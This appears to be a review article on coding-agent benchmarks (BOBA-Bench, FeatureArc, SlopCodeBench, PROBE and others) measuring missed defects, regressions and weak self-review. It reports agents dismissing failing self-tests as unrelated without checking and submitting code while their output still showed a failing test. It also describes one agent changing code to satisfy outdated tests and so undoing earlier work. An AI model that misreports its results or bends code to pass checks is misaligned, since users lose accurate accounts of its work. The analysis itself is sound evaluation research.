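The researchers started with 11,609 candidate pairs of changes. In some, a maintainer had written that one change broke or followed up another. For more than 90%, the researchers used an algorithm called SZZ, which finds the earlier change that last modified the lines a fix altered. SZZ is often wrong because that earlier change may only have moved or reformatted the lines. On 376 fixes for which a maintainer had named the source of the defect, SZZ made 262 proposals, and 34% of them were wrong. Two language models screened these proposals and rejected most of the wrong ones, which left an error rate of about 8%.

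For the benchmark, the screening also removed pairs in which the second change added a feature or reversed an unpopular decision, since an agent could hardly foresee either. This left 2,262 pairs. The researchers rebuilt the software for each pair and ran the tests. They kept only the 815 pairs in which the second change's tests failed on the code from the first change and passed after the second, with similar checks on the first change's tests. A language model then wrote the task descriptions. The researchers discarded pairs whose descriptions gave away the defect or forced the agent to reproduce it, and drew the final 212 from the remaining 492. These pairs come from 35 repositories in four languages, and the median time between the first pull request and the fix was 88 days.

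A co-author who had not worked on the benchmark checked a tenth of the pairs and found that about 91% of those clearly contained a fix for a defect that the first change had caused. The others were debatable.

#### What the agents missed

On average, eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of attempts, but they both completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. So about three out of four changes that passed the original tests still contained the defect. Qwen3.8 Flash Next, an open-weight model, completed the most tasks, 92.0%, but only 20.8% of its attempts also avoided the defect. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of attempts.

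The defects were usually small. The researchers estimated that 125 of the 212 would each take a developer less than 15 minutes to fix. In one task, the agent had to reorder the steps a library follows to build a class from its declared fields. One of the steps calls a user-supplied function, which often returns a generator, a Python object whose values can be read only once. In the new order, the library read the generator twice and found nothing the second time. All eleven models missed the fix, a single line that stores the values first.

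Models avoided 18.5% of the defects that cause a visible error and 12.5% of those that silently produce a wrong result, counting only attempts that also completed the task. Silent defects made up 129 of the 212 cases.

To see whether the agents could have fixed these defects, Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of each one and the code as it stood just before the human fix. The models repaired 91.2% of the defects. In the original experiment, the same five models had completed the task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. Failures on the task itself lower that figure, but even among the changes that completed the task, only about 27% were free of the later defect, so the main difficulty was noticing the problem.

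#### What the score can't show

Foresight-SWE includes only defects that got past the developer who wrote the change and anyone who reviewed it before it was merged. Human developers would therefore score zero by construction, so we can't use the 14.8% to judge whether agents are better or worse than people at foreseeing problems.

Suppose developers foresee 80 of every 100 potential defects, and agents foresee the same 80. Developers avoid those 80 when they write the code, so there are no later fixes for the benchmark to include. It draws only on the other 20, and agents would score zero despite being as good as the developers. A fair comparison would need a set of defects chosen without regard to who had missed them. The benchmark also doesn't show how often an agent's changes contain hidden defects in everyday work, because most tasks don't come from a history of somebody's mistake.

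An agent can also avoid a defect without foreseeing it. If the human developer broke something that used to work, an agent that changes very little will pass the later tests. This may be why Qwen3.5-27B, which completed only 18.4% of the original tasks, passed more of the later tests on average than Qwen3.8 Flash Next did (26.0% against 22.9%). Patel and colleagues avoid rewarding this by requiring agents to pass both sets of tests.

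Training data could raise or lower the score. Patel and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized the later fix would score higher, so such memorization can't explain the low scores. But a model that had memorized only the first pull request might copy it, including the defect.

### Prompts, reviews and more reasoning

Patel and colleagues also tested whether simple instructions would help. One prompt asked the agent to look for edge cases before, during and after the work, and to study how other code used the part it was changing. In another setting, the agent did the task as usual, then ran the review command built into Claude Code or Codex on its change and fixed anything it found. The first number in each cell is the percentage of original tasks completed, and the second is the percentage completed without the later defect.

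| Model | No extra step | Edge-case prompt | Review afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 / 18.4 | 82.5 / 31.6 | 69.8 / 24.1 | 70.3 / 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 / 24.5 | 75.5 / 32.5 | 68.4 / 35.8 | 64.6 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 / 17.0 | 44.8 / 13.7 | 57.1 / 18.4 | 42.5 / 14.2 |

The edge-case prompt worked well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed four fewer tasks than before but produced 28 more changes that were complete and free of the later defect. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on both measures with the same prompt.

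Reviewing afterwards helped all three models avoid defects, although the paper's introduction says review tools had no such effect. Reviewing also broke working code. After reviewing, GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 more changes that passed both sets of tests, but the number that passed the original tests fell from 179 to 148. If the reviews started from the same changes, they broke at least 17% of those that had passed the original tests. Even Claude Opus 5, which gained most from reviewing, avoided far fewer defects than it could fix when somebody described them.

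An agent that looks for problems tends to change more code, which can do harm even when it finds a real problem. In a task on aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, Claude Opus 5 without extra instructions took the same approach as the human developer and introduced the same defect. With the edge-case prompt, it anticipated the later fix, but it also tidied up other code, which made it fail the original tests.

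Aman Mehta tried two other instructions and found almost no effect. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug and its plan before editing raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, while Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8%. When asked to write a failing test first, GPT-5 succeeded 44.0% of the time, though the number of tasks it submitted every time but never passed fell from 19 to 16. An agent that misreads the bug can complete both steps without correcting its mistake, as it can with self-tests. The edge-case prompt may work better because it leads the agent to look at other parts of the code, where it can find new information.

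More reasoning seems to help in some cases. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Achint Mehta, 2026) compared 90 runs in which agents built the same application, a shared board for team meetings, from one detailed specification. A human evaluator checked 14 requirements and counted a run as flawless if everything worked without a corrective prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, had 5 flawless runs out of 18 (28%) at its "High" reasoning setting and 16 out of 18 (89%) at "xHigh". The extra reasoning raised the cost by only 9% to 29%.

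Some of the runs also had a browser tool, with which the agent could open and inspect the application. The tool raised the median cost by 42% at the lower reasoning setting and by 68% at the higher one, but the applications worked no better. Across all 90 runs, 55 of the 100 first-attempt failures concerned installing, starting or deploying the application, where the tool couldn't help because an agent can't inspect a page that never loads. The evaluator also worked directly in Windows, while the agents may have used a different environment on the same machine, so an application could run for the agent and then fail for the evaluator. The tool didn't seem to help with visible faults either. In a small comparison using the older Claude Opus 4.6, such faults appeared in three of seven runs with the tool and one of seven without it.

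The benefit of more reasoning is less certain than the jump from 28% to 89% suggests. The study involved only one application, and Achint Mehta did not assign the settings at random. In a separate set of runs, agents also received a paragraph asking for an attractive design, and only one of six runs was flawless at each reasoning setting. With these included, 6 of 24 runs were flawless at the lower setting and 17 of 24 at the higher one, still a large difference. The results also don't show whether the extra reasoning prevented mistakes or helped the agent catch them before it submitted.

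The most common failure was deployment with Docker, which packages an application so that it can run on other machines. Deployment failed on the first attempt in 40 of the 90 runs. In all 40, the agent fixed the problem after one message from the evaluator, which described what had gone wrong without suggesting a cause or a solution.

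## Sequences of requests in which nobody reports a failure

The 40 failed deployments were easy to fix because somebody tried each application and described what went wrong. A developer who delegates a series of changes may not test the code after each one. The agent then carries out each request on the code left by the previous one, forming a request chain. A mistake that the agent misses stays in the code, but each later request that involves the same part of the project gives the agent another chance to notice it without help.

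Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026, BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc, show how often agents take that chance. Both run hidden tests after every request and never give the agent the results.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench, published in November 2026, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for consecutive changes in which developers had edited both the code and its tests, and selected requests by the same fail-to-pass rule as SWE-bench. Language models then wrote a description of each request from the tests, without seeing the developers' code. The benchmark has 280 chains of twenty consecutive requests each. The developers' own solution to a request changed a median of 73 lines.

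The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation that contains only the new description. It can read and run everything in the repository, including its own earlier changes, but it has no record of the requests that led to them. When it submits, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that the developers later changed. The next request follows whether or not the tests pass, and the agent isn't told that it is working on a chain. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

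The results depend heavily on what counts as success.

| What has to succeed | Average | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| One request, on the developers' own checked code | about 95% | 93–97% |
| One request inside a chain | 74% | 66–84% |
| A whole chain, judged by the code after request 20 | 51% | 39–67% |
| A whole chain with no miss or regression on the way | 39% | 28–56% |

Most of the drop from 95% to 74% comes from counting old mistakes again rather than from a loss of skill. A request inside a chain counts as complete only if the earlier requirements work too, so a feature the agent got wrong in request 3 can make requests 4 to 20 count as failures even if the agent does the new work perfectly. Agents made a new mistake in only 8.6% of the 55,545 graded requests. In another 18.3%, the only problem was an old failure still in the code.

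The fall to 39% is close to what independent successes would produce, since a 95% success rate on each request would give 36%. In chains with no failure so far, the chance that the next request would fail stayed between about 2% and 7%, depending on the model and the part of the chain. A constant failure rate for each model predicts its share of chains without a failure to within three percentage points. The share would therefore be about as low even if mistakes never made later work harder.

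Detection matters after the first failure. In the first attempts at each chain, 12,401 tests failed, and 27% of them passed again later, usually within one or two requests. Of the 1,697 attempts in which something broke, 360 ended with every test passing. These recoveries account for the difference between 51% and 39%. Some may be luck, since an agent can replace faulty code while handling a later request without noticing the fault, and BOBA-Bench doesn't separate these cases from those in which the agent found the mistake.

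Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models on 58 of the chains with three other harnesses, including Codex, and none of the combinations completed more chains than before.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anybody had checked it

A request late in a chain might fail because agents write code that works but is hard to build on, or because the code contains a mistake. To tell these causes apart, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same next request on different versions of a project.

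The first comparison used two correct versions of the code, one written by the developers and the other by the model, which retried each request until its code passed the hidden tests. Agents did almost as well on the model's own code, with success across eleven models one point lower on average and at most four points lower for any model. The comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because each model failed to produce a usable correct version for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects.

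In the second comparison, the agent had made a mistake on the previous request and nobody had told it. The table shows how often it then failed the next request's tests, excluding tests that failed only because of the earlier mistake.

| Model | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed mistake | The requests from the middle column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
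| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The first two columns show a failure rate 15 to 24 points higher after an unnoticed mistake. Part of this difference may arise because agents tend to make mistakes in difficult stretches of a project, where the next request may also be difficult. The last column accounts for this by covering the same requests on correct code. Roughly half of the difference disappears for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of it does for Kimi K3. The remaining differences are about 9, 15 and 19 points. The estimate for Fable 5 is uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

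This control isn't perfect either, because the agents working on the developers' code started a fresh conversation, while the others continued the one in which they had made the mistake. It is also unclear exactly how the damage spreads. It doesn't seem to spread only through edits to faulty code, since the penalty was still between 14 and 26 points, with wide margins of error, when the next request involved no edits to that code. New code can call a faulty function without editing it, which may be part of the explanation.

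Despite these doubts, unnoticed mistakes hurt agents' performance on later requests far more than working on agent-written code did. When an outside message led agents to repair a mistake, they failed the next request about as rarely as they did on code that had never been wrong.

Agents also failed more often when earlier failures remained in the code. In the main runs, they passed 91% to 97% of requests when no earlier failure remained, and 61% to 83% when three or more did. Sequences with three or more failures are probably harder to begin with, so this difference overstates the effect of the failures themselves.

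### One feature in one continuous session

The agents in BOBA-Bench could no longer see the old requests, which could explain why they missed old mistakes. In FeatureArc, which Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent published in October 2026, the agent works in a single session, with the earlier requests and its own earlier work still in its history.

Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature as developers extended it over two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage adds `app.run()`, which starts a job. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the job to finish. The third lets the feature accept files. A fault in `app.run()` can therefore break every later stage.

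Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation by what the user says after a failed stage:

| Level | What the user says about the failure |
|---|---|
| L1 | How to fix it |
| L2 | Which behaviour is wrong |
| L3 | Only that the stage failed |
| L4 | Nothing, just the next request |

FeatureArc tests L4. Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and had the whole feature working at the end in 49.3% of runs. First-stage success is much lower than BOBA-Bench's 95%, probably because FeatureArc's stages are much larger. The developers' version of the median stage changed 426 lines of source code.

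Compounding also explains much of this drop. Agents passed a stage about 70% of the time when they had passed every earlier one. A typical task has between three and four stages, which implies a success rate of roughly 25% for the whole feature, close to the actual rate.

These results stand out because the agents rarely recovered. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, compared with 22.6% when they had failed it. The gap was nearly as large, 72.6% against 29.0%, when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. Part of the gap arises because weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage, but the gap is larger than the 28-point difference between the best and worst agents over all stages.

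#### How often the agents noticed

Three language models read the trajectories and labelled whether the agent noticed its earlier error in each stage that followed a failure. The agent never noticed it in 94.9% of these stages. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the detection rate d is about 0.05 and the repair rate r is about 0.68.

The 94.9% miss rate is counted per stage, so an error that survives five further stages counts as five misses, and the chance that an agent eventually notices a given error is somewhat higher than 5%. The 50 errors that agents noticed were probably among the more obvious ones, and perhaps easier to fix than the rest. The labels are fairly reliable. One researcher labelled 60 stages without seeing the labelling models' answers and agreed with them on 56. But a disagreement of about 7% is large next to a detection rate of 5%, so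 the true detection rate could easily be a few points higher. One of the three labelling models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested, and it had the lowest share of missed errors, 90.2%.

The agents also were not told to check their earlier work, so the result shows how often they do so on their own initiative. They might find many more mistakes if they tried. Their behaviour hardly changed after a failure. When the previous stage had failed, nine of the ten agents made 4% to 18% more tool calls than when it had passed, but testing took up about the same proportion of their calls.

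Limited memory explains little of this. In long sessions, a harness may shorten the earlier history to make room for new work, but success was only five or six points lower in stages where it had done so. Long descriptions made a similar difference, while whether the previous stage had passed made a difference of almost 48 points.

### Why self-tests mislead

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests in 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%).

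The larger stages of FeatureArc show the same pattern. The last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the last self-test failed. Of the stages that came after a failed one and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

Testing more of the description helps somewhat. Stages in which the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion passed 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some. But a test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong answer, as in the floatformat example. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from correct code, checked every criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden tests. In just over half of these, the agent had used the wrong logic or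 misread the description. In about a quarter, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the request.

The agent could have found some of these mistakes without testing. In 228 failed stages, the hidden tests wouldn't compile with the agent's code, usually because of an interface mismatch such as a missing function or a parameter of the wrong type. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current description or an earlier one, so the agent could have caught them by comparing its code with the text.

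#### When a self-test fails

Agents usually dismissed the warning from a failing self-test. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed before it. The agent could have checked this by running the same test on the code as it was at the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

The explanation was sometimes right. Nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests, so the self-test may have been faulty or irrelevant. But the agent seldom found out whether it was. In a chain of requests, a failure that existed before the current change may also be the agent's own mistake from an earlier request. A baseline check only shows that the current change didn't cause the failure.

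Cuadron and Gupta found similar cases in a sample of 300 silent misses. In at least 43 of them, the agent's output before submission mentioned a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the last mention still reported that test as failing.

Checking which tests already fail does not always stop an agent from breaking earlier work. In one chain, on a Python library called lkml that reads and writes a data-modelling language, requests 2 and 3 had established that a named block should appear without a colon after its name. Two older tests in the repository still expected the colon, because the updated versions were hidden. In request 4, which was about lists, Claude Fable 5 ran the visible tests and saw these two fail. It confirmed that they had failed before it started, then added the colon so that all the tests would pass. The new feature worked, but adding the colon undid the work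 of requests 2 and 3. The benchmark was partly responsible because it left the outdated tests in place, although the other nine models avoided this mistake on their first attempts.

### Regressions and memory between requests

The colon is an example of a regression, a change that breaks something that had been working. In BOBA-Bench, agents caused regressions in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. Regressions made up 44% of first failures, and most broke behaviour that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature worked and only older behaviour broke, so a developer who tried only the new feature would have accepted the change.

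A chain built from cleo, a library for command-line programs, shows how a careful agent can break earlier behaviour without noticing. Request 8 added three decorators, which are markers placed above a function to change how it works. Two of them were supposed to register the function as a command when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for earlier expectations to respect, found that the decorators were new, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". The decorators were its own work from request 8, and the contract was in a description that it no longer had access to. It redesigned the decorators so that they no longer worked alone. All 41 visible application tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Three other models broke the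 same behaviour in their first attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke it in all eight of its attempts.

FeatureArc seems to contradict this, because regressions were uncommon in its runs. Of the runs in which the new behaviour had worked at every stage, 7.3% had lost some of it by the end. Of the runs in which the whole feature worked, 3.3% had broken something else in the project.

Much of the difference comes from chain length. In BOBA-Bench, agents caused a regression in about 2.5% of requests. At that rate, roughly 40% of 20-request chains would contain a regression, but only about 7% of three-request chains would. The two benchmarks define regressions differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that memory explains less of the difference than the raw percentages imply.

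Memory seems to help agents avoid mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta had earlier run some of the models with one conversation for the whole chain. In those runs, Claude Fable 5 got through 66% of chains without a failed request, compared with 36% when every request started a new conversation. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 44% and 33%. Cuadron and Gupta did not set up these runs as a controlled comparison, so other differences may have contributed.

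Once a mistake was in the code, keeping the conversation history made much less difference. When three models continued from the same faulty code, the failure rate on the next request differed by at most about four percentage points between the old conversation and a new one. The agents in FeatureArc had their full history and still missed nearly all of their earlier errors. A likely reason is that the history contains the agent's earlier conclusions about its work and the tests that seemed to support them.

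### Did the descriptions state what the tests required?

The hidden tests in both benchmarks may require behaviour that nobody described, as some tests did in the two SWE-bench versions that OpenAI audited.

Wang and colleagues tested the objection on the cases where it is most plausible. They sampled 60 stages in which the agent had started from correct code, checked every criterion and seen its tests pass, but had failed the hidden tests. For each stage, a researcher looked up the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. A description stated it outright in 34 cases, and it followed from the descriptions in another 12. In the remaining 14, it followed from the agent's starting code. All 60 expectations therefore had a basis, but one researcher made all of these judgements, and a reader could reasonably dispute whether an agent should have inferred a requirement from existing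 code.

BOBA-Bench went through more checks, nearly all of them by language models. Three models compared the descriptions with the tests, and the researchers dropped the few on which the models never agreed. Two models also tried to carry out the descriptions on the developers' code. They solved 78% of those in the final benchmark and never solved another 20%, despite 16 attempts at each. In the finished chains, agents' pass rate on that 20% was only about one to four percentage points lower than on the rest.

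Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after seeing the results. In each, a model had passed a hidden test when starting from the developers' code but failed it when starting from its own correct code. The test therefore depended on some detail of how the developers had written the earlier parts.

Some of the tests were still flawed. GPT-5.6 classified all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts and flagged the benchmark as the possible cause in a third of them. A second model then reran 1,733 doubtful or unclassified cases. It attributed 795 of them, or 17% of all failures, to the tests and 743 to the agent. If 17% of the first failures in chains were false, correcting them would raise the share of chains without a failure from 39% to about 46%, so more than half would still contain a real failure. The true correction may be smaller, since GPT-5.6 flagged the benchmark less often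 in first failures than in later ones.

The 17% is uncertain, because two models that classified an earlier set of failures chose the same label only 55% of the time. Human reviewers have not yet checked the descriptions. The strongest evidence that the tests are usually fair is that another model or attempt, starting from a correct state, passed 96% of the failed requests.

This objection also can't easily explain the comparison of code states. If a test wrongly rejects a correct change, the next request still starts from correct code and should be no harder than usual. Such false failures would make unnoticed mistakes look less harmful than they are.

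### Programs that become harder to extend

The descriptions in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, leave some of the requirements for the agent to work out. In each of its 36 problems, an agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program over three to eight steps. One program begins as a tool that searches Python files for exact text, and later has to handle other languages and recognise patterns in the structure of the code. As in BOBA-Bench, the agent starts each step without the earlier conversation.

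None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the 196 steps. That share rises to 28.1% without the tests from earlier steps, and to 66.8% with only the tests of behaviour that the description stated or showed. Newer models have made little progress. GPT-6 Astra passes every test in 16.3% of steps on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark.

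The gap between 28.1% and 66.8% suggests that many failures involve cases the agent had to infer. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence about how well agents detect their own mistakes than the scores on the other two benchmarks, whose instructions were meant to state everything the tests required.

Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark also measures what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the human code and 2.3 times as verbose, meaning that more of its lines were repeated or unnecessary. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, repeating nearly the same block of code for each of seven options.

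There is only weak evidence that this kind of untidy code causes failures late in a chain. A prompt that warned against wordy and overcomplicated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion score from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In BOBA-Bench, agents did almost as well building on their own correct code as on the developers' code, and the gap did not grow steadily between the fourth request and the fourteenth. Untidy code may cause more trouble over hundreds of requests, but neither benchmark is long enough to test this.

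## Agents asked to judge code, their own included

The agents in the request chains rarely noticed their earlier mistakes, but nobody had asked them to look. In other experiments, researchers showed a model some code with a description of what the code should do and asked whether it was correct.

A reviewer can err by accepting wrong code or by rejecting correct code. A model can avoid either error alone by rejecting everything or accepting everything. A useful reviewer has to reject wrong code much more often than correct code.

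### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta tested this on code from the BOBA-Bench runs. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. The reviewer could write and run tests, and had up to 60 model calls to decide whether to accept the code, reject it or abstain.

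The reviewers judged about 53% of the implementations correctly, when accepting everything would have scored 50%. The table shows six of the ten. A reviewer told a pair apart if it rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
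| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but only about 58% of its verdicts were correct.

GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the right ones. If it had rejected code at random at those rates, it would have accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one in about 25% of the pairs. It did so in 9%, and did the reverse in about 7%. It gave both versions the same verdict in the remaining pairs, which were more than four out of five. Its verdicts therefore seem to depend much more on the request than on the code. For instance, it may reject almost any implementation when the request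 is demanding or ambiguous.

Testing made little difference to the reviewers' error rates. The reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and their error rates in those reviews were within two percentage points of their overall rates. Claude Opus 5.5's tests failed the incorrect version and passed the correct one in 13% of pairs, while each other model's tests did so in at most about 8%.

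The sample was hard to judge, because for every wrong implementation, the agent that wrote it had already missed the mistake. Some of the hidden tests were also flawed, but this can't explain much of the result. If 17% of the "wrong" implementations were actually right, as the benchmark's failure analysis suggests, a perfect reviewer would accept 17% of them, far below the observed 77%.

In everyday use, the reviewers' rejections would be even less informative, because most changes are correct. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes are wrong. At the rates above, Claude Opus 5.5 would reject 23 of the wrong changes and about 70 of the correct ones, so about three out of four rejections would be mistaken. GPT-6 Astra would reject about 60 of the wrong changes and more than 500 of the correct ones.

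### Judging one's own code

Each model reviewed its own implementations as well as other models', and several accepted wrong implementations more often when they were their own. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The difference was four or five points for GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5, and the other four models showed no clear difference.

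A likely reason the models favoured their own code is that a model reads a request in much the same way when it reviews as when it writes. If it misread the request the first time, the faulty code will look to the model like what the user wanted. Labels can't explain the preference, because the models didn't know which code was theirs.

The OpenAI models were also more lenient with their own correct code, rejecting 14% to 34% of it, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. Having a different model review their code would therefore catch more of their mistakes, but it would raise the number of false alarms by nearly as much. The new reviewer would mostly just be stricter, and would still be poor at telling correct code from incorrect code.

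### Short programs with planted bugs

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports almost the opposite result on easier code. Six models from six companies reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 612 of which contained a bug. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

One of the bugs was in a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function is supposed to call itself with smaller numbers until it reaches the answer. Claude Haiku traced the call for 35 and 21, saw that it led to a call with 14 and 21, and showed that the function would then keep calling itself with 14 and 21 forever. It proposed a fix that passed the tests.

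Many of the models' apparent false alarms were justified, because the programs they rejected had been labeled correct but failed on unusual inputs, such as numbers too large for Java's integers. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the problem and fix it. Farrag searched the rejected programs for such faults and confirmed 39 that earlier checks had missed. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer had already named the fault. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs that a model had rejected.

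At the higher rate, a reviewer that saw 1,000 programs, 100 of them wrong, would catch 99 of the wrong ones and reject about 53 correct ones.

The kind of mistake probably explains most of the gap between the two experiments. A planted bug is a small error in an otherwise working program, and the requirement is short enough to check line by line. Many of the programs are also well-known exercises, so the models may have memorized the correct solution. In BOBA-Bench, the median description has nearly 500 words, and the code is work that a capable model submitted as finished. The fault may be a requirement that the model left out, or old behaviour that it broke elsewhere in the project. A detection rate measured on one kind of mistake is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

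### Searching a whole project for bugs

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) set a more open task, asking agents to audit a project's code rather than judge a particular change. The researchers took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then counted how many of these bugs the agents found in the old code.

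Two models that audited each project in a single session reported fewer than 100 bugs each across all 20 projects, and found less than 1% of the bugs the maintainers fixed. Dividing the projects into 740 small audits raised this share roughly tenfold. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8%. At low effort it found 11.4%, and the improvement came mainly from reporting more bugs. Precision, the share of reported bugs that match one the maintainers fixed, fell slightly from 7.5% at low effort to 6.7% at high effort. No configuration's precision exceeded 8.1%.

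Most of these reports were real bugs, even though measured precision was low. A panel of models tried to reproduce a sample of the reported bugs by running the code, and confirmed 84% of those that matched no maintainer's fix. The researchers graded 180 reports themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. Maintainers leave many real bugs unfixed for years, so Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect finder, which reported exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

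The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing branches for types of input the code should support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. A wrong comparison is often visible in the code itself, but noticing a missing case requires knowing what the program is supposed to accept. Recognizing the agents' own mistakes in the request chains often required that kind of knowledge too, because the agents had misread a description or implemented only part of it.

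#### The flaws in PHP

Agents have also found serious flaws. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that AI had helped find (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). OpenAI called the problem "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), the firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them, though outside experts stressed how much such work depends on human guidance.

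The agents' part in the other discovery is less clear. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the flaws came up in an ordinary security audit in 2024. The PHP team put off fixing it, partly because nobody knew how to use it to run commands on a server. Both flaws drew serious attention only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. The review may have added evidence that the older flaw was dangerous rather than discovering it.

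In the BOBA-Bench reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 55% of the wrong implementations and rejected 42% of the right ones. It can do much better in an audit because the two tasks differ in several ways.

One difference is that an auditor can prove a finding by showing an input that crashes the program or lets a stranger run commands on the server. Either result is a fault, whatever the developers intended. A reviewer deciding whether a new feature does what the user asked for has no such test, because the answer depends on what the user meant, and running the code doesn't show that.

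An auditor also needs only one success. It can follow a hundred leads, discard the 99 that come to nothing and report the one that works, so its mistakes waste time but never reach the developers. A reviewer has to give a verdict on every change, and accepting a change implies that it contains no mistakes, which is much harder to establish than the existence of a single flaw.

People also tend to hear about audits that succeed. The PHP case shows that agents can help find critical flaws in important software, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

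Repeating a search finds more bugs, but the runs find and miss many of the same ones. In Paina and colleagues' experiments, a single run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. If every run had an independent 15.9% chance of finding each bug, five runs would have found 58%.

### Bug reports about code that already works

The reviewers and auditors were free to conclude that nothing was wrong. But when an agent receives a bug report, the report implies that the code needs a change. Sometimes no change is needed, for example because another developer has already fixed the bug.

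Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built FixedBench, a benchmark of bugs that had already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each and gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could add tests or documentation. The five models tested made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and the fix was the latest change in the project's history.

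Mehta ran a smaller version of the same test, with ten tasks and 50 runs for each of four models. The models submitted a change in 60% to 90% of the runs. Only GPT-5 often declined to change anything, doing so in 40% of its runs. Mehta counted any submission that wasn't empty, possibly including ones that only added a test, so the rates may be somewhat higher than under Gloaguen and colleagues' stricter definition.

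In about a quarter of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unnecessary edit, it had recognised that the bug was already fixed, so not all of these edits were errors of judgement. The next table shows the results under different instructions.

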